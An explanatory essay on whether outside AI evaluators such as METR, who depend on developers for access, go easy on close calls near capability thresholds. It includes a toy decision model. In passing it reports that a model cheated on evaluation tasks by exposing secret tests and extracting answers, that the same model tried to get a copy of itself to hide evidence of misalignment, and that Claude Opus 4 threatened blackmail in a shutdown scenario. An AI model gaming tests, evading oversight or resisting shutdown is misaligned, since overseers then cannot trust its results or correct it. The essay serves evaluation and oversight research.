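# Access-dependent AI evaluators and leniency near fuzzy capability thresholds

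## Who tests frontier models from outside, and what makes a threshold fuzzy

In an external evaluation of AI, an organisation outside the company that built a model tests the model or reviews the company's claims about its risks. External evaluators focus mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They assess dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks and automating AI research. Developers have published frameworks that state at what level of ability they will add safeguards or stop, and external evaluators give a second opinion on whether a model has reached such a level.

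Outside evaluators need access to the model before its release, time to test it, and sometimes its written reasoning, internal data or interviews with staff. The developer grants this access and can refuse it next time, which gives evaluators a reason to stay on good terms with the company. They have room to be lenient when informed people cannot agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold. It remains an open question whether evaluators do go easy on developers, and whether they do so mainly in these cases.

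### The evaluators and who pays them

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), one of five organisations that come up repeatedly, is a nonprofit that studies AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Its donors include foundations, individuals and the UK government's AI Security Institute, and it has a small paid contract with the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the frontier ones, but it uses large amounts of free model time supplied by developers. According to its *Updates* page, METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

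So METR depends on developers for models and data, and hardly at all for money. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction when they code who controls an evaluator's resources. They count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own, but a provider's free credits as only partly its own, because the provider can take them back.

Apollo Research, based in London, tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic biological risk, writes some of the field's standard tests of virology knowledge. Both started out on philanthropic grants, but developers may also pay for outside testing. OpenAI offers every outside assessor compensation, either as a fee or as subsidised use of its models, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external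 testing* (2025). Some assessors, whom OpenAI does not name, decline it. The company says that no payment depends on the result.

The remaining two are government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. Because they are publicly funded, they don't rely on fees from developers, but they still get access to models by agreement with them.

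None of the five has a legal right of access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that companies often undertake outside assessments voluntarily. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. In practice, access can be brief, and Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies including Anthropic have since pledged, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A company can still choose its partner under such a pledge.

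### One test, from access to system card

METR's examination of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in the summer of 2026, is unusually well documented. METR (2026) worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement. It could send queries to the finished model and to a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails, while both stayed on OpenAI's machines. It could also read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before answering. OpenAI also provided a setup guide for its coding-agent software and updated answers to METR's risk questionnaire.

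METR then began running its suite of software tasks, from which it reports a "50% time horizon". To calculate this, METR records how long human experts need for each task, then estimates the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the time horizon measures difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended.

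METR did not consider any of its time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol robust, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same agent software. In one task it hid code in its interim submissions that exposed the secret tests it would face. In another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, well past the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

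METR still reached a verdict, relying instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-run trend in AI progress. From these, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond its contemporaries, and concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff reviewed and approved METR's text before publication. METR reports that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result.

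The evaluator's findings finally appear in the system card, the developer's published report on a model, which condenses weeks of work into a few paragraphs. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), SecureBio's assessment takes up four paragraphs, covering what it tested, its scores, some results on longer tasks, and an overall conclusion. Who writes these summaries varies. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) drafted the summary, Anthropic had the opportunity to edit it, and METR signed off on the final version. The developer can therefore shape the passage that most readers will see, even when the evaluator approves all of it.

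### Thresholds and close calls

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels, High and Critical, for each kind of risk it tracks. Under the definitions in the GPT-5.6 card, a model is High in biology and chemistry if it can give "meaningful assistance to 'novice' actors to create known severe threats". A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and build, without human help, working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) for "all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is to plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal.

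A threshold is fuzzy when its wording or measurement leaves informed people unsure whether a model has crossed it. A close call is a case where the evidence reasonably supports either answer. Close calls are not rare. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released models with extra protections because they could neither prove nor rule out that the models posed chemical or biological risks, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold.

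Developers also want outside testers most in these cases. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, calls third-party assessment particularly valuable for models that are approaching or have reached a threshold. It adds that outsiders who repeat a developer's tests usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

Part of the fuzziness comes from vague wording. It is unclear how many systems count as "many" and what makes one "hardened". Irregular, a security company that also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, reported that the model had found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let users with read-only rights alter and delete data in a popular database. OpenAI nonetheless placed the model below Critical because, in the company's own tests on hardened software, it produced no working exploit of critical severity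 in a standard configuration. That is a fair reading of the threshold, largely because the threshold includes the phrase "all severity levels". Without that phrase, the same evidence would put the model much closer to Critical.

UK AISI's results on the same model raise the question of what counts as hardened. GPT-5.6 Sol completed a 32-step simulated attack on a weakly defended company network in 7 of 10 attempts. On a second network, with antivirus software on every machine and outdated protocols switched off, it never finished but reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI cautioned that both networks were simpler and smaller than real ones.

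### Tests that no longer set a ceiling

Tests also become too easy as models improve, and better drafting would not fix that. Once a model passes nearly every task, evaluators know only that the limit of its ability lies somewhere higher, and they can no longer use the test to show that the model is below a threshold. This can happen quickly. OpenAI replaced an exhausted set of hacking challenges with 63 chosen because a recent model, GPT-5.3 Codex, seldom solved them, and GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 96.7% on the new set.

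Near the top of a test's range, the analyst's choices also matter more. In March, METR (2026) warned that its time horizons were becoming more sensitive to these choices as models exhausted the task suite. Correcting a single modelling mistake had just lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less. The three numbers for GPT-5.6 Sol, three months later, showed the same problem on a much larger scale.

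METR's November 2026 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that the abilities that matter for automating AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

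Tasks that models still fail give evaluators a rough upper limit on capability again, but they also bring human judgment back into the measurement at the point where an evaluator's independence matters most. A computer can check whether a program runs, but a METR employee has to judge whether a proposed evaluation is useful, and a different reader might be more generous.

Imprecision in human completion times matters little for the general direction of AI, but it matters more for thresholds, which apply to individual models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in those times. The rate at which time horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would shift the horizons of individual models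 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

### From a score to a harm

Even a precise score on a fresh test doesn't establish what the result means outside the test. OpenAI uses four sets of questions for its High threshold in biology, each with an "indicative threshold" taken from human experts' performance.

| Test | What the model must do | Expert mark used as threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|---|
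| Virology troubleshooting | Pick out every true statement about a laboratory problem | 31% | 55.5% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Repair errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 43.5% |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer questions that normally need hands-on experience | 80% | 84.1%, counting refusals as correct |
| TroubleshootingBench | Repair errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.0% |

The models passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI decided to treat them as High as a precaution. But the threshold concerns what a novice could do with the model's help, while these tests compare the model's written answers with those of trained scientists. OpenAI connects the two by hypothesizing that novices are held back mainly by a lack of practical laboratory skill, so a model that can troubleshoot experiments would remove the obstacle. This is sensible, but someone who thinks the real obstacle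 is materials or manual dexterity could accept every score in the table and still deny that the models had crossed the threshold. OpenAI acknowledges that its conclusion may change with further studies of how much a model helps people in the laboratory.

SecureBio's verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol is also hard to match to OpenAI's thresholds. SecureBio concluded that the model could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, but that it had important weaknesses in judgment. OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices. Its Critical threshold includes enabling an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", and considerable help for an expert might or might not amount to that. The model fell short on all three of OpenAI's own tests for the Critical level, but OpenAI also had to decide where to set the cutoffs, and it used a survey of 20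 experts to help set two of them.

### What leniency would look like

An evaluator is lenient when it judges a developer more favourably than a competent judge with no stake in the result would on the same evidence. This comparison is essential because a favourable verdict may be correct. METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol suited OpenAI, but reviewers with no stake in the result might well have agreed with it after seeing the same material. A critical report does not prove that an evaluator is independent either, since the evaluator can be severe about minor issues and lenient about the one that decides a release.

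Leniency has to be judged against what another evaluator would conclude on the same evidence. An evaluator with five days and only query access will miss things, and Charnock and colleagues argue that wider access would reduce the number of dangerous abilities that go undetected. Missing one favours the developer, but it is not a sign of leniency if anyone else with the same time and access would have missed it too.

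An evaluator is most plainly lenient when it says "below the threshold" where a disinterested judge would have said "above" or "impossible to tell". It can also be lenient in its wording while saying only true things. METR wrote that the cheating and concealment it saw in GPT-5.6 Sol were "a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment", reasoning that a company that detects and reports such conduct would probably detect worse. A less friendly writer could have opened with an incident OpenAI had disclosed, in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR did report that incident, and it warned that cleaner behaviour in future models might mean only that they had learned to avoid detection. It is hard to tell from outside which emphasis is fair.

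An evaluator can also be lenient earlier, when it chooses the tests. It can pick tasks that the model will probably fail, or give the model too few attempts and poor tools, and then report the score accurately. METR focused on capability rather than alignment (whether the model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions) because it considered capability the more important limit on catastrophic risk for the time being. That priority is defensible, but giving a reason for it doesn't rule out leniency, since a lenient evaluator would give one too.

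Finally, an evaluator can leave a finding out, either by choice or because its contract lets the developer block it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can, and expects this would make it much harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Readers could use that evidence to check a verdict or its wording, but not to check a result that the evaluator never published.

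## The case that dependence on access softens close calls

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR acknowledged that its reliance on strong working relationships with companies affected its work. The report followed a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and METR said these relationships affected both the pilot's design and smaller judgment calls. A company could leave the pilot without the public hearing of it, and METR set a "relatively high bar" for contesting a company's redactions. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and in some cases it left out an unflattering claim about a developer that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". METR still stands by its claims and conclusions.

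People who think access makes evaluators lenient see this as an insider's description of the problem. METR's staff knew they would need these companies again, and that was one of the things they weighed when a decision could go either way. It could influence them without anyone at METR lying or anyone at a developer making a threat.

The remark about omitted claims alone concedes little, since any careful author drops points that are weak and irrelevant. But METR mentions omitting only unflattering claims. This tilted the report towards the companies only if METR was more lenient with weak flattering claims, in which case the report was slanted even though every sentence in it was true.

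Such a tilt would matter most near a fuzzy threshold, where hardly any claim that a model has crossed it is solidly defensible. An evaluator who withholds unflattering claims until they are solid will write much the same report as anyone else when the case is clear, but a noticeably gentler one when it is close. However, METR omitted only claims that were both hard to defend and marginal to its assessment, and whether a model has crossed a threshold is rarely marginal. METR's statement is therefore much better evidence that dependence on access softens tone and supporting detail than that it softens verdicts.

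METR's candour is some evidence that it has kept its independence, because an organisation that had given it up would probably not have published such a paragraph. But the paragraph was fairly safe to publish, since METR was describing its own conduct and accused no company of anything.

### What an evaluator stands to lose

METR can find another donor, but only Anthropic can give it access to Anthropic's unreleased models. People who hold this view therefore worry about access even when an evaluator refuses developers' money. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies, which largely control what outsiders assess, who does the testing and what the public gets to read. Because so few companies build frontier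 models, an evaluator that falls out with one of them loses a large part of what it studies.

A developer can also cooperate less without openly refusing access. It can offer less time, an older model or fewer interviews, or pick another partner for the next release, and each of these has an innocent explanation. The evaluator has to guess which findings would cause trouble, and that guess alone may change what it writes.

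Individual evaluators also have something to lose. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes a hypothetical evaluator who receives a generous job offer from the company he is testing. He writes a favourable report because he fears losing the job and any further invitations if it is less than glowing. Bak-Coleman uses the story to attack AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations drawn up by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. The AEF-1 checklist covers whether staff work for the developer at the time of the evaluation, but it has no specific question that would reveal a job offer.

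The example is realistic. One evaluator who worked on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was in talks with Anthropic about a job, as Bak-Coleman points out with a link to METR's disclosures. The checklist entry for simultaneous employment was still, correctly, "No". Nothing suggests that the talks changed the assessment, but they gave the evaluator a personal reason to stay on good terms with the company.

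Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) say insiders have told them that evaluators cannot criticise developers publicly without losing access to their models. They also object that evaluators list developers as "partners" and measure success partly by the number of partnerships, which would make access a source of prestige as well as a working need. The insiders' report would be the most direct evidence that dependence on access softens close calls if it came with names, dates or a withdrawn invitation. But it is anonymous and secondhand, and shows at most that some people in the field believe public critics would lose access. That belief still matters, because an evaluator who holds it will act on it whether or not any developer would withdraw access.

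### Friends, funders and the right to be in the building

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company give ongoing, employee-like access to embedded evaluators "such as METR", and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) flatly answers no, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small to check it. Gyges's last objection, which concerns access, is that METR has no authority at Anthropic that the company cannot revoke.

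Gyges regards METR's closeness to AI companies as the most serious problem, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR has also disclosed that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some staff of AI companies. Gyges writes that an accountant would generally count as conflicted after living with or dating someone at the audited firm, or if the accountant's managers had that kind of history with the firm's managers. By that standard, METR would probably have to step aside from assessing Anthropic.

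The argument about money is less direct. METR accepts free use of AI companies' models, which are the main product those companies sell. Gyges puts the resale value of this access at many millions of dollars, but adds that METR would never resell it. The argument also concerns Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI. Its main backers have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works there and is married to Anthropic's president. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, it funded the organisation from which METR split off. It also funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that programme gave METR ten million dollars. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would end up, but admits to having no proof.

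Gyges compares METR's roughly 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, with the thousands employed by the company they evaluate. The essay turns to access only after this, and introduces it as perhaps the least of the objections. A bank cannot opt out of supervision, but METR's staff know that Anthropic can remove them if they don't "play nice".

Of these complaints, understaffing explains weak oversight but not lenient verdicts. Friendship could well make an evaluator lenient. But if friendship is the cause, a law permanently guaranteeing METR's access would change very little, and METR would be about as lenient towards its friends in clear cases as in close ones, unless it also feared exposure. Only revocable access, which Gyges ranks last, makes METR's ability to keep working depend on favourable verdicts.

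Gyges also infers leniency from METR's circumstances, without identifying a verdict that was too lenient. Defenders of evaluators reply that people also move between regulators and banks, because few people understand finance well enough to supervise it, and that people often disagree in public with former colleagues and housemates. Both points are fair, but they show only that close ties don't guarantee a lenient verdict. Close ties could still make one more likely.

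Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, applies METR's own conflict-of-interest policy to METR. Under that policy, staff should write down every potential conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same donors, charities and job moves linking BP and Shell to an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures". Most people would probably trust that evaluator less. But Bak-Coleman says explicitly that the argument is partly about public perception, and an arrangement can look bad to a reasonable outsider even if it produces the same verdicts as an evaluator without those ties.

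METR has been more modest about its role than some of its admirers. In an older forum post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight, and it described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots. So some of Gyges's anger is better directed at Amodei's comparison to bank supervisors. That comparison became more important in October 2026, a month after Gyges wrote, when Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access.

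Anthropic lists independence as a requirement for evaluators and says they should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator of unreleased models seems unable to fully meet the operational part, since it cannot do the work without the company's cooperation. Deeper access makes the standard harder to meet. A team with an employee's view of the company will notice more, but it will also have more to lose if the company ends the arrangement.

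### An illustration with numbers

A small calculation shows why the pressure would concentrate on close calls. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the quantities in it. Suppose that an evaluator must say either "crossed" or "not crossed" and picks whichever answer it expects to cost it less. Five things matter:

- *q* is the probability, given the evidence, that the AI model has crossed the threshold.
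- *d* is checkability, the chance that a wrong verdict will later come to light.
- *R* is the cost to the evaluator of a wrong "not crossed" once people find out.
- *F* is the cost to the evaluator of a wrong "crossed" once people find out.
- *aA* is the expected loss of access from saying "crossed": the added chance of losing access, *a*, times what the access is worth, *A*.

If the evaluator says "not crossed", it is wrong with probability q, and the mistake comes out with probability d, so the expected cost is qdR. If it says "crossed", it is wrong with probability 1 − q, which gives an expected cost of (1 − q)dF. It also pays aA, and it pays this even when it is right. The evaluator therefore says "crossed" only if qdR is greater than (1 − q)dF + aA, which rearranges to:

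q > (dF + aA) / (d(R + F))

The right-hand side is how strong the evidence has to be, and it is the sum of two parts, F / (R + F) and aA / (d(R + F)). A judge with no access to lose would face only the first part, so the second part is the leniency. Because d is in its denominator, the same small worry about access adds far more leniency when mistakes seldom come to light.

Let R and F both equal 10 and let aA equal 1, which makes the expected loss of access a tenth of the cost of an exposed mistake. An evaluator with no access at stake says "crossed" whenever q is above 0.5. The dependent evaluator requires q to be above 0.56 when d is 0.9, above 0.75 when d is 0.2, and above 1.0 when d is 0.1. In the last case it never says "crossed", because q is a probability and cannot exceed 1.

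Moving the bar changes verdicts only for cases that fall between the old bar and the new one, and fuzzy cases are more likely to fall there. The table counts how often each evaluator would say "crossed" for 60 hypothetical fuzzy cases, with q spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8, and 60 clear ones, half with q at 0.02 and half at 0.98.

| Evaluator | Bar | "Crossed" in 60 fuzzy cases | "Crossed" in 60 clear cases |
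|---|---|---|---|
| No access at stake | 0.50 | 30 | 30 |
| Dependent, d = 0.9 | 0.56 | 24 | 30 |
| Dependent, d = 0.2 | 0.75 | 5 | 30 |
| Dependent, d = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

At a checkability of 0.2, the dependent evaluator gives the right answer in every clear case that a disinterested judge would get right, but it rules "not crossed" in 25 of the 30 fuzzy cases that such a judge would have called "crossed". Someone who reviewed only its clear cases would find nothing wrong. At 0.1, the leniency extends to clear cases too, although clear cases should rarely be that hard to check, because evidence strong enough to make a judge almost certain usually makes a wrong verdict easy to expose.

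Fuzzy questions are often hard to check, but later events can settle some questions that divide informed people now. In the week before a model's release, it may be unclear whether the model can break into well-defended networks, and a few months later the answer may be obvious because thousands of outsiders have tried it. But outsiders may never learn whether a model inside a company could speed up AI research by some stated amount.

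There is little published evidence on that second kind of question. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR reported that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether someone softened or withheld negative findings. If dependence on access does soften close calls, judgments about automated AI research are the first place to look for leniency.

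### What the calculation leaves out

The evaluator in this illustration loses nothing from a wrong verdict that nobody discovers. Suppose instead that it loses 5 in self-respect from any wrong verdict, half of what it loses in reputation from an exposed one. The bar at d = 0.1 then falls from 1.0 to about 0.58. So the result depends heavily on how much the people involved mind being wrong when nobody finds out, and many evaluators chose this work because they fear a catastrophe from AI.

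Such people may also think that missing a danger is much worse than raising a false alarm. If R is 30 while F stays at 10, the bar at d = 0.2 is 0.375. This is more lenient than the 0.25 the same evaluator would use with no access at stake, but stricter than the bar of a judge who treats both mistakes as equally bad. Dependence on access can therefore make an evaluator more lenient towards the developer while leaving it cautious overall.

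Proponents of this view reply that feeling bad about a wrong verdict protects an evaluator only if it knows the verdict is wrong, and in a close call the evaluator can sincerely come to prefer the more convenient reading. The calculation treats q as a fixed number that the evaluator gets from the evidence. Whether a stake in the answer shifts the evaluator's estimate of q is a question for psychological experiments. If it does, honesty offers less protection where the evidence is most ambiguous.

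The calculation also leaves out the option of saying "we cannot tell". Later events can hardly prove that answer wrong, and it probably annoys a developer less than "crossed" does, so a dependent evaluator has good reason to choose it. But it is also often the correct answer to a close call, so a run of hedged verdicts is little evidence of leniency by itself.

The campaigners for a ban on superintelligence reject the 0.5 bar. They hold that a company doing something this dangerous should have to prove that it is safe, and that outside evaluation reverses the burden by letting the company continue until somebody demonstrates a danger. Someone who takes this seriously might treat a threshold as crossed whenever q is above 0.05, which would count every fuzzy case in the table as crossed. By that standard, even an evaluator with guaranteed access would look lenient if it weighed both mistakes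 equally. Findings about evaluators' incentives can't resolve this disagreement, because it is about how much risk to accept under uncertainty.

### What would count for and against the view

The most direct test would be to give competent people with nothing at stake the same evidence an evaluator had, without its verdict, and have them reach their own. If dependence on access softens close calls, these readers would agree with the evaluator in clear cases but say "crossed" more often than it did in close ones. The gap would be widest on questions that nobody can check later. Redactions make this test hard to run today, because the readers would need the private evidence and the developer decides who sees it.

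Open-weight models offer a rougher comparison. An evaluator needs no permission to test them, so it has no access to lose by being strict. If dependence on access causes leniency, the same evaluator should judge comparable evidence more strictly for an open-weight model than for one that only the developer can provide. It should also become stricter on close calls, but not on clear cases, once its access is secure.

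If evaluators were instead equally generous in close and clear cases, that would suggest the cause is the friendships and shared outlook that Gyges describes rather than access. If independent readers of the same evidence reached the same verdicts as the evaluators, even on questions that are hard to check, that would be strong evidence against the view.

Verdicts that put an evaluator's access at risk are also evidence against this argument. An evaluator acts against its incentive to protect access when it says a model has crossed a threshold, the developer has said otherwise, and nobody else can check. METR came close to this when it judged that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, though that verdict was less risky to give because METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low.

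Dependence on access could soften evaluators' reports even if no developer has ever cut off an evaluator after a harsh one. If evaluators soften their reports enough to keep their access, no developer will need to punish anyone, and the record will look the same as it would if no developer had ever minded criticism. Retaliation would be strong evidence that dependence softens reports, but its absence is evidence against this only if evaluators have been publishing findings that a developer would want to punish.

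## The case that evaluators' verdicts hold up

People who trust evaluators' verdicts accept that evaluators need access, but think evaluators need credibility even more. If no developer has ever cut off an evaluator for a harsh report, they think the more likely reason is that developers tolerate criticism, because an evaluator nobody believes is of no use to them. The other explanation is that evaluators soften their reports beforehand.

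An organisation like METR has little to offer except its judgment. If it declared a model below a threshold while knowing that was false, it would gain only another round of access. If a leaked document later proved what it had done, readers would doubt everything else it had published, including its reports on other companies. Donors who had paid for honest warnings would stop giving, and other developers would gain nothing from inviting it in. Even the developer it had protected would be worse off, because the favourable reviews it had received earlier would look worthless.

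Anthropic's stated reason for using outside evaluators fits this argument. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything behind them, since some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious users. It therefore shows the material to evaluators, who publish evidence and conclusions. This achieves nothing if readers think the evaluators will approve whatever they see.

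A sceptic could reply that a developer only needs an evaluator who looks fair. The developer would ideally want one who is strict about everything outsiders can check and lenient about the rest.

### Money from elsewhere

METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon without taking a fee from any of them. The $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August 2026 will pay for risk assessments, investigations of AI incidents, and research on autonomous abilities and on AI that improves itself. METR's first large institutional award brought it about $17 million (*New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). The new commitments come to about $2 million for each of its roughly 35 employees, though donors may pay them over several years.

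With that much money, METR can refuse a developer's terms and still pay its staff. It can also compete for researchers whom AI companies want to hire. METR's founder, posting on a forum as elizabethbarnes, gave this competition as a reason to raise more, and conceded in the same post that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". For example, METR was then open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, provided they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding. METR has since ruled such donations out, which makes sense if it thinks its reputation is worth more than the donations.

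An evaluator that does no paid work for developers can still receive money from the industry. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows the nonprofit evaluator to charge developers, but it had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce publishes these figures and gives no funder editorial control. Apollo Research bars staff from evaluating any organisation in which they have a financial interest, and it refuses work that would misrepresent its results.

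None of these policies would make up for lost access, so the argument also has to show that developers need evaluators.

### What a public promise changes

An evaluator has more leverage over a developer that has publicly promised outside review. If the evaluator quits, the developer has to find another or explain why it has none, whereas a developer that made no such promise can release its next model without an outside evaluator and few people will notice. The evaluator can use this leverage to ask for more time, more data or the right to publish.

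The terms Anthropic gave METR suggest that evaluators have some bargaining power. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that six METR evaluators had moved in and that Anthropic could not veto the publication of their conclusions. Favourable conclusions from evaluators it could silence would have convinced few readers, even though a veto might have protected Anthropic from bad publicity.

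Political suspicion also makes credibility more valuable to evaluators. While companies and officials were still debating who should do the evaluations, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. An evaluator that hopes for a permanent role has to overcome that suspicion, and being caught doing a developer a favour would confirm it.

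But Anthropic could keep its promise without METR. It also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. Each extra candidate makes it easier for Anthropic to stop working with METR. However, an expert in biological risk can't necessarily judge how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR's bargaining power is probably greatest on that subject, because few others have the skills.

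A threat to leave also works only if the public would hear about the departure. In METR's pilot assessment earlier in 2026, a company could withdraw without public notice, so it had much less to lose by doing so. Henry Papadatos, who directs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that companies' openness was welcome but "only based on their goodwill".

### A bias towards alarm

Some critics think evaluators are more likely to exaggerate danger than to play it down. Many people founded or funded evaluators because they feared an AI catastrophe, and an evaluator that kept finding nothing alarming might struggle to justify more funding. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that "the current environment doubly incentivizes dramatic capability evals". One incentive is the attention that frightening results get in the press and on social media. Reporters seldom distinguish between models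 that misbehave often and those that rarely do, and "the headline is almost as good with 1% as with 50%". Leicht also points out that many evaluators share funders with organisations that lobby for more evaluation.

Others have put the charge more bluntly. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, who called the methods behind tests for scheming "effectively designed to grab headlines". Séb Krier of Google DeepMind wrote that most papers on scheming "interpret cherry-picked results". Harry Mayne, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, said that people in AI safety talk about showing policymakers "scary demos" to attract funding. Mayne thought this tactic was valid but should be kept separate from scientific benchmarks.

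This criticism followed a paper from UK AISI, itself an evaluator. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They thought the earlier researchers had read human traits into the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. They acknowledged that some studies of scheming were already well designed, but urged researchers in the field to avoid the same mistakes, and said they wanted better methods because they took the risks seriously. An institute that profited from alarm would have had little reason to publish such a paper.

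The most notorious example in Transformer's account came from researchers at Anthropic, not an outside evaluator. They gave models access to a fictional user's emails, which showed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, said the aim was to make the demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible" to teach people what the risks look like.

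The other incentive Leicht describes helps explain why a developer would publicise such results. A model that can hack or scheme is also impressive technology, so alarming findings can advertise it. Evaluators can therefore exaggerate a model's abilities and still be lenient about its release, and the developer benefits from both. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a critic who fears human extinction from AI, argues that evaluations have "ended up helping AI Corporations".

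Evaluators' funding doesn't show which way they lean. Bak-Coleman traces much of it to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and has given heavily to work on AI risk. Donors' fear of AI could push an evaluator towards alarm, while their investments in AI companies could push it towards leniency.

### How METR chose a headline

METR has described how it handled a result that surprised its own staff. In a randomised trial, experienced open-source programmers worked more slowly when allowed to use AI tools than when not. Many METR researchers believed that AI was advancing quickly and worried that the world was unprepared. The result also seemed to conflict with METR's earlier finding that AI could complete tasks that take people an hour or two.

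*Notes on Scientific Communication* (METR, 2025) explains why METR led with "AI Slows Down Developers". The staff had considered "Developers Overestimate Speedup", because they had stronger evidence that programmers misjudged the effect than that AI slowed them down. They also suspected that the slowdown might not hold for other ways of working or later models. But they realised that playing it down would mislead readers if METR was overestimating AI. They added details about the programmers, projects and tasks to the chart's title and subtitle because they expected many people to see only the chart.

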